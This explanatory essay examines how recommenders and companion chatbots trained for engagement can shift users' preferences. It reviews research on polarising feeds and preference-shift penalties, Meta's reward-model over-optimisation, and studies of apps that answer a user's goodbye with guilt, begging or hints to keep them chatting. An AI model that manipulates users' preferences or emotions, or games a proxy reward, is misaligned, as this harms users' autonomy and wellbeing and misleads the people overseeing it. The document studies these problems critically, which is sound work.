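Suppose a feed chooses between calm videos and outrage videos. A calm video always gets 5 units of engagement. An outrage video gets 4 at first, and each showing raises the next one's engagement by 1, up to 9, because the user acquires a taste for outrage.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
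| Always calm | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 50 |
| Always outrage | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 75 |

A short-sighted system, which maximises only the next step's engagement, compares 5 with 4 and shows calm content. The comparison never changes, so it shows calm content at every step and earns 50. A far-sighted system, which maximises total engagement, shows outrage from the first step and earns 75. Its running total is one unit behind after the first step, level after the third and ahead from the fourth, so planning four steps ahead is enough to make outrage the better choice.

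Engineers often use a discount factor instead of a fixed number of steps, so that each step's reward counts for a fixed fraction of what it would have counted for one step earlier. If the feed runs indefinitely, promoting outrage earns more total reward whenever that fraction is above about 0.51, and values above 0.9 are common.

The far-sighted system only needs to learn from past data that showing outrage now leads to more engagement later; it needs no goal concerning the user's tastes, and has none. The short-sighted system is not entirely safe either. If it happens to show outrage twice, perhaps while trying out unfamiliar content, outrage will score 6 on the next showing, and the system will choose it from then on.

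### When selection favours drift

Keeping a system short-sighted is difficult. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied systems that can raise their scores either by predicting users better or by changing users to make them easier to predict. They call the incentive to change users "hidden" if it exists but the system does not act on it.

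In one test, a program repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate with its future self. Cooperating lowers the current step's reward by half a point and raises the next step's by one point. Training counts only the current step's reward, so the program should never cooperate, and under a standard training method it almost never did.

The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Large populations often learned to cooperate. Each program was still short-sighted, but selection favoured those that were collecting the benefits of earlier cooperation. This happened even with selection after every step, because a program that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step and is receiving the reward for it. Q-learning, another common method, failed in three of five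 runs without any selection, apparently because the program's successive choices were correlated.

The team also built a toy news recommender that predicts which type of article a user will click on and puts that type at the top. Showing a topic always increases the user's interest in it, and users return more often when the top article interests them more. Population-based training made the predictions more accurate, but it also made users' interests change faster and further, and the mix of users change faster. When accuracy was below 60%, population-based training caused less drift than ordinary training, so only fairly good predictors seem to have exploited their effect on users' interests.

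Krueger and colleagues state that drift occurs in this environment "by construction". They found that a change in the training procedure can increase the drift while the performance measure stays the same.

Platforms also select among recommenders when they test several for weeks and launch the one with the most engagement. This selects over a longer period than any of the recommenders may plan for. If one version happens to make its users easier to engage, the company will count that as an improvement. The AI agents at YouTube and Kuaishou can run such selection much faster. The comparison with the simulation is loose because companies test far fewer versions, but a short-sighted reward is still not a complete safeguard.

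Krueger and colleagues tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves each program between copies of the environment so that it cannot benefit from changes it made earlier. On a platform, this would mean regularly reassigning users between versions of the recommender. Context swapping worked in the simple tests, with some exceptions in small populations, but not in the news recommender.

### Polarise first, satisfy later

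Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated a feed that can plan ahead. It makes 30 recommendations to a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and is rewarded for clicks. A "strong left" user initially clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the rest. Each time the feed shows such a user a right-wing article, the user becomes more likely to click on left-wing ones, up to a limit of 75%. The feed has no direct access to these probabilities, only a record of what it recommended and what the user clicked on.

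The researchers trained the feed by Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward from each choice in each situation. With left-wing users, it mostly showed left-wing and centrist articles in the first quarter of the session to find out what they liked. In the second quarter it mainly showed right-wing articles, although these got few clicks. In the second half it mostly returned to left-wing articles, which the users were now more likely to click on. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it treated four kinds of users it had not encountered in training the same way. Chatbots trained on simulated users have also learned to single out susceptible people.

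A made-up example shows why the recommender polarises users early. Suppose showing one right-wing article raises the user's chance of clicking on a left-wing article from 40% to 44%. The right-wing article has a 10% chance of a click, so showing it instead of a left-wing one loses 0.3 expected clicks. If 20 left-wing articles are still to come, the increase adds 0.8 expected clicks. If only seven are to come, it adds 0.28, which is less than the 0.3 lost.

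The feed learned this three-stage strategy, but Kasirzadeh and Evans had assumed the polarising effect that makes it work. They based the effect, in greatly simplified form, on research in which exposure to opposing views made people more partisan. The simulated centrist was immune to this effect, and the feed simply showed centrist articles to that user.

They chose a basic form of Q-learning because, with enough training, it provably finds the best policy. Polarising users is therefore the best strategy under these rules, but it remains unclear whether a large commercial system would find it. A crude rule that recommended at random for ten steps and then stuck with the most successful source earned only slightly less reward, although its random phase also polarised users a little. A company might therefore lose little by avoiding the polarising strategy, but the system kept learning it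 in repeated training runs.

The simulated feed has to give up clicks to show people their opponents' views, whereas Epstein and colleagues found that X users engaged more with posts they disagreed with. A feed on X that optimised only for immediate engagement could therefore show people such posts without planning to change their preferences.

Other researchers had proposed fixes for reward tampering, in which a system interferes with the formula that scores it. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that most of these fixes do not carry over to recommenders that change their users' preferences. Such a recommender changes the user who does the clicking, while the formula still counts clicks as reward. Several of the fixes require that the system's observations carry no information about the hidden quantity it might tamper with, which would prevent a recommender from learning from clicks.

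In principle, the system could build a model of the user's initial preferences and earn reward for the clicks this model predicts, instead of the clicks it actually gets. This would remove the incentive to change the user's preferences. But a user who later became interested in politics for reasons unrelated to the recommendations would keep getting recommendations based on their initial preferences.

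### Penalising departures from a predicted path

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, try to avoid this by letting the reference preferences change too. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a model on logs of what users saw and chose. The model infers the preferences that would explain each user's choices and predicts how those preferences will change.
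2. Use the model to simulate how preferences would change if the feed picked items at random. This path, which the team calls the natural preference shift, stands in for having no recommender.
3. Treat preferences close to this path, or to the user's initial preferences, as safe. To measure how far a new policy departs from them, compare how much the user values the chosen items with how much someone with the safe preferences would value them.
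4. Train the new policy on simulated users, with an objective that favours items that suit the safe preferences as well as the current ones.

The objective in the last step is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_t \Big[\hat r_t(u_t) + \nu_1\,\hat r_t(u_0) + \nu_2\,\hat r_t(u_t^{\text{nat}})\Big]$$

where $\hat r_t(u)$ is the value of the item chosen at step $t$ to someone with preferences $u$. The user's current preferences are $u_t$, the initial ones are $u_0$, and $u_t^{\text{nat}}$ are those the user would have had by then under a random feed. The weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ determine how much the safe preferences count, and the experiments set both to 1.

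The team tested this on simulated users whose preferences are directions on a circle. Following a rule adapted from economic theory, the users gradually adopt preferences they expect the feed to satisfy. Users whose preferences lie in two regions of the circle also choose less randomly, so a feed can get more engagement from them. The researchers trained short-sighted and far-sighted policies with a standard reinforcement learning method. The table shows the total value of the items users chose, judged by each set of preferences.

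| Policy | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Random-feed preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Far-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Far-sighted, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the far-sighted policy earned the most engagement by moving users into one region of the circle. The users' eventual choices had slightly negative value when measured by their initial preferences. The short-sighted policy moved them the same way, but less. The team designed the environment so that a far-sighted system would have a reason to cause this drift, so the drift is not a discovery.

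The penalty greatly reduced the drift. It also lowered engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, a fall of about 30%, though Carroll and colleagues describe the decrease as slight. The high sum in the last row is to be expected, because the policy was trained to maximise it.

In the more informative test, the model learned from logs replaced the true rules of user behaviour, since a real company would have only the model. The penalty still worked, with a true sum of 15.52 compared with 3.36 for an unpenalised policy trained the same way. The model's estimate was nearly right for the penalised policy, but it put the unpenalised policy's sum at 7.17, more than double the true figure. A learned model of users is another proxy, and this one was least accurate for the policy that most needed checking, although it still ranked the policies correctly.

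### The choice of baseline

Using a random feed as the baseline is the weakest part of the method. In the calm-and-outrage example, a random feed would show outrage half the time, so the user would acquire the taste anyway, only more slowly. Applying the penalised objective to that example, with both weights set to 1, gives these scores:

| Content shown for ten steps | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Random-feed preferences | Sum |
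|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 50 | 50 | 50 | 150 |
| Outrage | 75 | 40 | 62 | 177 |

Outrage still scores higher than calm content. The last term is meant to discourage the system from changing the user, but it gives outrage a 12-point advantage, so increasing its weight would widen the gap. If the baseline were a feed with no outrage, the term would give calm content a 10-point advantage. Outrage would still win by 155 to 150, but calm content would win if the two weights added up to more than 2.5.

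A field experiment shows that the problem also arises on a real platform. Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, gave two million users of an Indian short-video platform randomly picked posts instead of a personalised feed. On average they saw 27% fewer "toxic" posts, meaning abusive political posts of a kind that targets India's Muslim minority. But users who had previously seen the fewest toxic posts now saw about 13 a month instead of 10. If a random feed were the baseline, that increase in exposure would count as natural.

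Carroll and colleagues present the random feed as a rough substitute for a user who could consider all the available content and choose freely, which no real user can do. Using initial preferences as the baseline has a different problem, because earlier recommenders may have shaped users before the records begin. The team suggests estimating what those users were like at the start and simulating a different history for them, but this relies on the same kind of learned model.

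### Whose preferences count

Even a perfect prediction of how preferences would change leaves open which preferences the system should serve. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, set this problem out formally. They add a variable $\theta$, the person's cognitive state, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action $a_t$ can change both the outside situation $s_t$ and the person:

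$$(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}) \sim T(\,\cdot \mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t), \qquad \text{value of the step} = R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

The value of a step depends on $\theta$, so any objective has to specify which $\theta$ to use. Showing outrage content ten times is worth 40 under the user's initial tastes, 75 under their tastes at each moment and 90 under their final tastes. Showing calm content ten times is worth 50 under all three.

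The paper compares eight objectives. In the table, the example column assumes that the user would see only calm content without the system.

| Objective | Preferences that judge each step | Choice in the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those held at that moment | Outrage | Rewards changing users so that later steps score higher |
| Final reward | Those held at the end | Outrage | Ignores all earlier objections |
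| Initial reward | Those held at the start | Calm | Can lock in preferences the user would have outgrown |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the user would have had without the system | Calm | Gives no credit for improving on that path |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those held at that moment, but the system must not alter their course | Calm | Blocks helpful influence too |
| Myopic reward | Those held now, with no planning | Calm | Misses delayed harm |
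| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Depends on the set | Someone has to choose the set |
| ParetoUD | All reachable sets, none of which may judge the result worse than inaction | Calm | May allow nothing except inaction |

Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning resemble the first objective, because each click reflects the user's preferences at the time. In their example, an AI system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob values the first exposure at −100, but it changes his preferences, and he values each later one at +100. Over three or more steps, the best policy under real-time reward is to turn him into a conspiracy theorist. They prove more generally that, in simple cases with one irreversible change, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change if the user's average reward would be higher afterwards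 than it could ever be without the change.

Shortening the planning period removes some of these incentives but creates others. Clickbait raises engagement now and erodes trust later, so a system that optimises only for immediate engagement will keep recommending it. That was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer planning periods.

Standard chatbot training is closer to final reward, because people rate a reply after reading it. If flattery or false authority in the reply wins them over, they rate it higher.

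Judging a system by its users' initial preferences has its own problems, although it seems to remove the motive for changing anyone. If a therapy chatbot learns what a user wants while that user still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, it would keep encouraging those patterns even if the user would otherwise have come to question them. This standard can also reward change. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life. An assistant that serves his initial preferences would push him into it and keep him there.

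Collecting new ratings does not solve this problem, because they would reflect any change the system had already caused.

The more cautious objectives avoid much of this by ruling out influence that people might welcome. ParetoUD, the paper's own proposal, is the most appealing of the eight because it allows influence that every version of the person would consider at least as good as inaction. A tutor who teaches someone to enjoy mathematics might pass this test, but Bob's conspiracy feed fails because the original Bob objects to it.

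However, this method has the same baseline problem as the penalty, because what passes depends on what counts as inaction. If the alternative to the feed were a blank screen worth nothing, ten showings of outrage would pass, because each is worth 4 even by the user's original tastes. They would fail if the alternative were a calm feed.

The mathematics also doesn't show whether a change in preferences is good or bad. If the example were about jazz instead of outrage, every number could stay the same, but most people would regard the far-sighted feed as a good teacher. Carroll and colleagues make the same point by telling a more benign story with the numbers from Bob's case.

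Asking users whether they endorse a change is of limited help, because the system may have influenced that judgement too. In another of the paper's examples, a woman asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. The assistant, trained to maximise her later satisfaction, instead soothes her worries about her health, and she ends up eating badly and contentedly, which would have horrified her earlier self. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending the formalism so that people can also value or reject changes to their own preferences. This would allow her original request to be taken into account, but someone would still have to decide when it should override what she wants now.

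They remain cautiously optimistic, since people often help friends whose wishes change without a theory of how to do it. This is fair, but a recommender that optimises for engagement is rewarded for keeping people on the platform, and friends don't usually have a similar incentive.

### How far evidence from real users supports the simulations

These results apply to a real platform only if recommendations change what users want, the change increases engagement, and training exploits it. The evidence is strongest on whether recommendations change people, but even that evidence is mixed.

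Kalra's experiment is one of the largest to suggest that users' tastes are hard to change. The random feed cut the time people spent on the app by 35%. Users shared 20% fewer toxic posts, but became 18% more likely to share each one they saw. A survey of more than 8,000 users found no difference in political attitudes afterwards, and was precise enough to rule out a change of five percentage points. Kalra estimates that a 1% fall in exposure to toxic posts reduces sharing by only 0.16%, and concludes that users' existing tastes mainly drive their behaviour.

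That estimate comes from a model that assumes fixed preferences, so it does not independently test whether preferences change. The experiment also removed personalisation from people who were already used to it, so, as on X, any changes the feed had caused could have persisted afterwards.

A field experiment on a large Chinese short-video platform shows how hard it is to tell a new taste from one the platform had missed. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a 2022 campaign in which 28 celebrities recorded clips urging viewers to go to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform boosted these clips for randomly chosen users until each had received one. Late-night use rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, and engagement stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended.

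Luo and colleagues conclude that the clips revealed an existing interest in celebrities, and that the recommender then showed these users more celebrity content. In their view, the platform got better at predicting its users without changing them. But the calm-and-outrage example would produce similar data, because even a short-sighted system switches to outrage after two forced showings, and engagement stays higher. Luo and colleagues have other evidence for their interpretation, including changes in which kinds of content gained exposure. A more direct test would stop the recommender from updating for some of the users who received the clips. If those users still became more interested in celebrity videos, the clips would have changed them.

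Experiments with chatbots measure preferences more directly. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), people who talked to an AI made to seek a relationship with them became more interested in AI companionship than people whose AI avoided closeness. Their stated intention to seek it in future was 5.83 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 3.20 to 8.46). The effect was largest when the AI sought closeness only moderately. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports that sharing emotions with an AI made people more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. Participants made that choice immediately after the conversation, so the effect may not last.

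In these experiments, real people's preferences shifted in favour of the kind of product that caused the shift, as the simulations assume. But the researchers made the chatbots behave this way, and neither experiment tested whether training for engagement would produce the same behaviour.

The simulations may also exaggerate how passive users are. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, show mathematically that people who know a feed is influencing them can limit its effect on them by consuming less of it, while still getting some benefit. A follow-up, *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025), cites surveys in which people report managing their feeds strategically, and psychological theories in which opinions eventually return to a personal baseline. Consuming less helps only users who notice the influence,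 and it is less effective where the feed has also changed whom they follow.

Newer simulations use language models as users instead of hand-written rules. In *SimUSER* (2025), 50 simulated users who saw only action and horror films began rating those genres more highly, mostly after scrolling through more than 20 pages, although no rule specified this change. But the language model may have been trained on psychology papers that describe this effect, so its agreement with human studies is weak evidence of how large the effect would be on a real platform.

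Almost all of these models leave out creators. Dean and colleagues point out that most simulators treat the available content as fixed, whereas Facebook's interaction score changed what publishers and political parties posted. A feed could therefore change its users partly by influencing what creators produce, and a simulator with fixed content or a short experiment would miss this effect.

None of these field studies shows a deployed recommender changing its users because training rewarded the change. Kuaishou's OneRec-V2, for instance, does not yet optimise long-term value directly. If it starts to, the far-sighted systems in these simulations will better indicate what its training might favour.

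## Meta's AI characters: chatbots trained for engagement

Researchers designed the chatbots in the AI companionship experiments described above to seek closeness. Since at least 2023, companies have been training companion chatbots, which play friends, romantic partners or fictional characters, on engagement. Meta published the most detailed account of such training in March 2026. Meta's approach resembles an earlier experiment by a much smaller company, Chai Research.

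### Chai's reward for longer conversations

Chai runs an app with millions of daily users. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) explains how the company built a reward model using labels from user behaviour, without paying anyone to rate replies. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user sent another message. Other versions used whether the user regenerated the reply, or how many stars they gave it.

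The chatbot was a small open language model that Chai had fine-tuned on novels, because training on ordinary dialogue made it bland. For each message, the chatbot wrote four replies, a reward model scored them, and the app showed the one with the highest score. Chai didn't retrain the chatbot on the reward. With a reward model trained on 12 million examples of whether users kept talking, choosing among replies this way raised the average number of user messages per conversation by 51%. Irvine and colleagues report a gain of up to 70% in their abstract, but the largest figure in their detailed results is 54%. That system also used a different chatbot, which had lengthened conversations by 16% without any reward model.

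Chai also followed groups of new users for 30 days. The table compares three reward models with having none.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not regenerate the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Irvine and colleagues assumed that captivating replies would lengthen conversations and bring people back. But the reward that lengthened conversations most raised retention least, while the one based on regeneration raised retention twice as much and barely changed conversation length. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points either way, so the exact ratio is uncertain. A plausible explanation is that people press "regenerate" because they dislike a particular reply, but keep typing for many reasons.

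### The cycle behind Meta's characters

Meta lets people create AI characters and share them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie and colleagues describe 15 versions of the model that plays them, all built on a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The first seven preceded the public launch in July 2024, and the other eight followed by April 2025. Each version went through roughly the same steps:

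1. Meta samples recent conversations that pass its privacy and safety filters. No character may supply more than 3% of the sample, however popular it is.
2. Annotators compare possible replies, and reward models learn to predict their choices.
3. Language models write several replies to each sampled prompt. The highest-scoring reply goes into the training data if it clears a threshold, and the new version learns to imitate it. Engineers call this rejection sampling.
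4. Reinforcement learning then pushes the new version towards replies that the reward model scores highly.
5. The version goes through automated checks and a seven-day A/B test, typically with 10% of traffic in each group.

The annotators read the character's description and the conversation so far, then rank the candidate replies by how engaging they are. They also flag needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrite weak replies. In separate sessions they gently challenge a character to see whether it stays in role. The main reward is therefore a trained annotator's opinion of what is engaging. Meta preferred this to data on users' own behaviour because that data remained noisy even after heavy filtering.

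Annotators often disagree about what is engaging. When three of them judged each pair of replies, the trained reward models matched a randomly chosen annotator about 60% of the time, hardly better than the 59% for an untrained baseline. On pairs where all three agreed, the trained models were 71% to 73% accurate, compared with about 67% for the baseline.

The reward models also go out of date quickly. One trained on data up to September 2024 picked the preferred reply in 61% of that month's interactive chats but only 50% of October's, no better than chance. In live use, reinforcement learning on prompts from conversations with the latest version produced 10.6% more engagement per active user than training on prompts from older versions. Gao and colleagues had predicted a similar benefit from fresh labels.

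### Breadth and depth

Meta judges each version by two measures. If user $i$ engages in $d_i$ of the $D$ periods in a test, and $S_i$ is that user's total engagement, then for a group of $n$ users

$$\text{breadth} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{d_i}{D}, \qquad \text{depth} = \frac{\sum_i S_i}{\text{number of users with } S_i > 0}$$

Breadth is the average share of periods, probably days, in which people use the characters. Depth is the average amount of use among those who use them. Nie and colleagues don't say exactly what $S_i$ counts, but their appendix gives a user's "total sends" as an example, which suggests it counts messages.

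Suppose four people are in a week-long test. One chats on all seven days and sends 70 messages, another sends 20 over three days, a third sends six on one day, and the fourth never chats. Breadth is 11 active days out of a possible 28, or 39%, and depth is 96 messages divided by the three people who chatted, or 32. If a new version leads the third person to stop chatting, breadth falls to 36% but depth rises to 45, although nobody is writing more. A gain in depth is hard to interpret without knowing breadth.

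### The failure of version 12

Before a live test, Meta estimates how much a version has improved by giving it and its predecessor the same prompts. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the reward model scores the new version's reply higher, so 50% means no difference. Meta calculates one win rate on user traffic and another on internal traffic, which comes from staff and contractors. These are the results for the versions released after the launch:

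| Version | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.2% | 49.7% | −0.4% | +3.5% |
| 9 | 53.6% | 59.4% | +1.7% | +1.4% |
| 10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.1% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

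Version 12 appeared to be a large improvement, the biggest Meta had made, based on its win rate on user traffic. But on internal traffic, its replies scored lower than its predecessor's more often than not. In the live test, breadth stayed flat and depth fell by 2.9% (95% confidence interval −5.6% to −0.2%), a small loss that was only just statistically significant.

Nie and colleagues call this overfitting. Training had pushed the model towards replies that suited the user conversations the reward model was trained on, and into a region where the reward model's scores were unreliable. This is the kind of over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured in the laboratory, but it occurred in a product with millions of users.

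Nie and colleagues also describe a spike in emoji use around versions 11 and 12, and say they corrected it by changing the annotators' guidelines and the mix of training data. Their table of results doesn't show this spike. Emojis appeared in 16.7% of version 12's replies, down from 20.2% in version 10 and 27.8% in version 1. The 238.5% increase they quote for emojis matches the rise in replies containing lists, from 3.9% to 13.2%. Emojis may therefore have had little to do with version 12's failure.

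A separate experiment does show how emoji use can increase during training. The team removed all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, so using more could not earn a higher score. The average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the model copied the style of earlier turns in the conversation. Meta now cleans up the prompts as well as the reward.

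### A ceiling on the score

After version 12, Meta decided that win rates should stay below 65%, and ideally around 60%. It also treats a large gap between the two win rates as a warning. The ceiling is somewhat like a divergence penalty, but it limits increases in the score rather than changes in the model's behaviour.

Nie and colleagues say that versions 13 to 15 kept to this limit and that their success supports it. But version 14 had a win rate of 68.1% on user traffic and the largest gain in breadth of any version, and version 11 also exceeded 65% and did well. The gap between the two win rates is a better warning sign, since it was 27 points for version 12 and no more than 11 for any other version. Meta can't establish a reliable threshold for either measure, though, from only one failure.

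The reward model's win rates also exaggerated progress in the pre-launch versions, when nothing had visibly gone wrong. People who compared each of these versions with its predecessor preferred the new one between 50.2% and 52.5% of the time, while the reward model's win rates ranged from 53.6% to 57.6%. For version 4, the reward model's win rate was 57.4%, but people preferred the new version only 50.2% of the time, which is almost no improvement. Meta made these human comparisons only before the launch, so there is none for version 12.

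### Why thumbs-up made a poor reward

Meta also trained models to predict users' own behaviour, including whether they would give a reply a thumbs-up and whether they would continue the chat within ten minutes. In a small study, these two models ranked versions of the chatbot much as the annotators' reward model did, but Nie and colleagues concluded that they were unsuitable as direct rewards for reinforcement learning.

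People rarely give a thumbs-up to a clarifying question. They wait for the answer, so the model learns to favour long answers over useful questions. They also tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery and phrases such as "have a good night" are common. Nie and colleagues connect this with the sycophancy that OpenAI found in ChatGPT. Something similar happened when Meta trained its assistant on hearts and the assistant began saying goodbye too early.

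The share of positive reactions also varies between activities, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A model can therefore predict reactions from the activity, without assessing the reply. A character trained on these predictions might learn to steer conversations towards the activities that get the most positive reactions. The models also gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation.

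Meta still uses both models to help choose replies during rejection sampling. A biased score does less damage there than in reinforcement learning, because it only affects the choice among replies that a language model has already written. In reinforcement learning, the policy can keep moving towards whatever scores highly. But if two replies are otherwise equally good, rejection sampling still favours the one more likely to keep the user talking. That reply enters the training data, and this happens again with each new version. Chai's system also only selected among existing replies, and it lengthened conversations by half.

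### What the gains consist of

If every gain in the live tests lasted and compounded, versions 8 to 15 together raised breadth by about a fifth and depth by roughly three-quarters. These totals are probably too high, because a week-long test can include a novelty effect that soon wears off. Some of the improvement came from new features. Letting users ask for images raised breadth by 1.7%, which accounts for nearly all of version 9's gain. In version 10, the characters began sending images without being asked.

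The share of test-chat replies that broke a character's instructions also fell, from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. The share of replies that a language model classed as positive in tone rose from 47.3% in version 1 to 63.0% in version 8, the last version with a figure. About half of this rise came before the public launch. The chatbot's tone may differ from the user's mood.

Other abilities declined, though this probably matters little to people who want to chat with fictional characters. Version 7 solved 50.5% of a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 68.0% for the Llama model it came from. On a set of short programming tasks, it solved 66.6%, compared with 86.0% for the Llama model. By version 14 the mathematics score had risen to 58.7%, but the programming score had dropped to 55.8%.

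Meta's safeguards against reward hacking are more thorough than those most companies have described. The win-rate ceiling, the comparison of user and internal traffic, the checks on length and emojis, and the limits on thumbs-up data help prevent or detect a score that rises without a matching rise in engagement. They would not detect engagement that rises without benefiting users.

Version 13's 19.4% gain in depth could have come from conversations that users wanted on reflection, or from ones they found harder to stop, as in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues. Meta's figures would look the same in either case.

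Nie and colleagues describe the conversations as centred on "entertainment, social connections and well-being", but report no user survey or measure of wellbeing. Safety classifiers and adversarial testing screen for harmful content but don't measure whether people are glad they spent an hour chatting. Breadth comes closest to measuring considered preferences, since it counts return visits. Meta could learn more by surveying a random sample of users, as it does for Reels, or by asking annotators which reply would be better for the user as well as which is more engaging.

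### When the user says goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how companion apps respond just after a user tries to leave, when engagement and preference clearly conflict. The researchers tested six apps, none of them Meta's. They had a language model play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with a companion and then say goodbye. They collected 200 responses to these goodbyes from each app.

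On five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the responses were manipulative. In some, the chatbot complained that the user was leaving too soon or implied that it would suffer. In others, it hinted at something the user would miss. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, produced no manipulative responses.

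Training for longer conversations could explain these rates, but so could a character's written instructions or the melodrama in the fiction that language models learn from. Chai, which had published how it rewarded longer conversations, had the lowest rate of the five. This counts against a simple link between such training and these replies, although Chai's system may have changed since 2023.

The researchers then tested whether the tactics work on people. After a 15-minute chat with a companion, 1,161 participants sent a goodbye and received one of six replies. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

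| Companion's reply to the goodbye | Average further time | Average further messages |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user well | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Mentions one more thing it wants to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Grabs the user's arm and forbids them to go | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Demands an answer before they leave | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Protests that they are leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Says it exists only for them and begs them to stay | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

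Curiosity explained the extra messages when the companion had hinted that it had more to say, and anger contributed in all five manipulative conditions. Enjoyment did not explain them. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in three-quarters of them the user repeated that they were leaving. Many users were polite. One participant, whose companion had begged them to stay, wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol".

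Chai's simplest label and Meta's measure of whether a user continues within ten minutes would both count that message as a sign of an engaging reply. A reward model trained on either could learn to score a needy farewell above a polite one. Hearts and thumbs-up push the other way, towards ending the conversation early. Meta's annotators might reject a reply in which the character grabs the user's arm, but they would find it harder to reject one that hints at one more thing to say, because their task is to pick the more engaging reply.

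The experiment is limited because the researchers paid the participants and told them when to say goodbye, and each participant chatted with the companion only once. An extra minute of chat also does little harm in itself. But in a later experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that the same tactics made people more inclined to stop using the app. As in Chai's retention test, what prolongs a conversation may do less to bring the user back, so a company that tracks return visits has some chance of noticing the problem.

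### Heavy users

There is less evidence on longer use. ConnectSafely's *Meta Empowers Parents to Supervise Teen Interactions with AI Characters* describes a study that followed nearly a thousand people using ChatGPT. Emotional engagement was rare, but higher daily use was associated with more loneliness, emotional dependence and problematic use, mainly among a small group of heavy users. This correlation does not show that heavy use causes harm, since lonely people may turn to chatbots more often. De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI companions relieved loneliness. Both findings could be true if most people benefit and a minority come to depend on the chatbot.

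Meta's depth measure is an average, so it cannot distinguish these groups. If all users start at the same level, a 20% increase could mean that everyone sends a fifth more messages, or that one user in ten sends three times as many and nobody else changes. The second pattern would be much more worrying, but Nie and colleagues do not report how the gains were distributed.

### Restrictions for teenagers

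Meta has since changed who can use its characters and what they can talk about. In 2025 Reuters obtained internal documents suggesting Meta's guidelines allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the examples were inaccurate and that Meta had removed them. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews media for families, rated the companion-style versions of Meta AI unsafe for anyone under 18. According to eWeek's *Meta Rolls Out New AI Parental Controls Amid Rising Concerns*, Meta now blocks romantic and sexual dialogue with teenagers.

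In October 2025 Meta announced controls that would let parents block particular characters or turn off one-on-one chats with all of them. Mosseri and Wang (2025) wrote in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* that teenagers could use only a limited group of characters, on subjects such as education and sports. Parents could already limit a teenager's use of the app to as little as 15 minutes a day, including time spent talking to AI. A time limit restrains engagement regardless of what behaviour the characters' training rewards. Mosseri and Wang do not mention any change to that training.

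On 23 January 2026, before those controls were ready, Meta said it would pause teenagers' access to the characters worldwide while it built a new version. The pause also covers people who say they are adults but whom Meta's software identifies as probably under age. Teenagers kept access to the general assistant. Fortune (2026) reported that the announcement came days before a trial in New Mexico over claims that Meta had put children at risk of sexual exploitation, and that the company gave no date for the new version.

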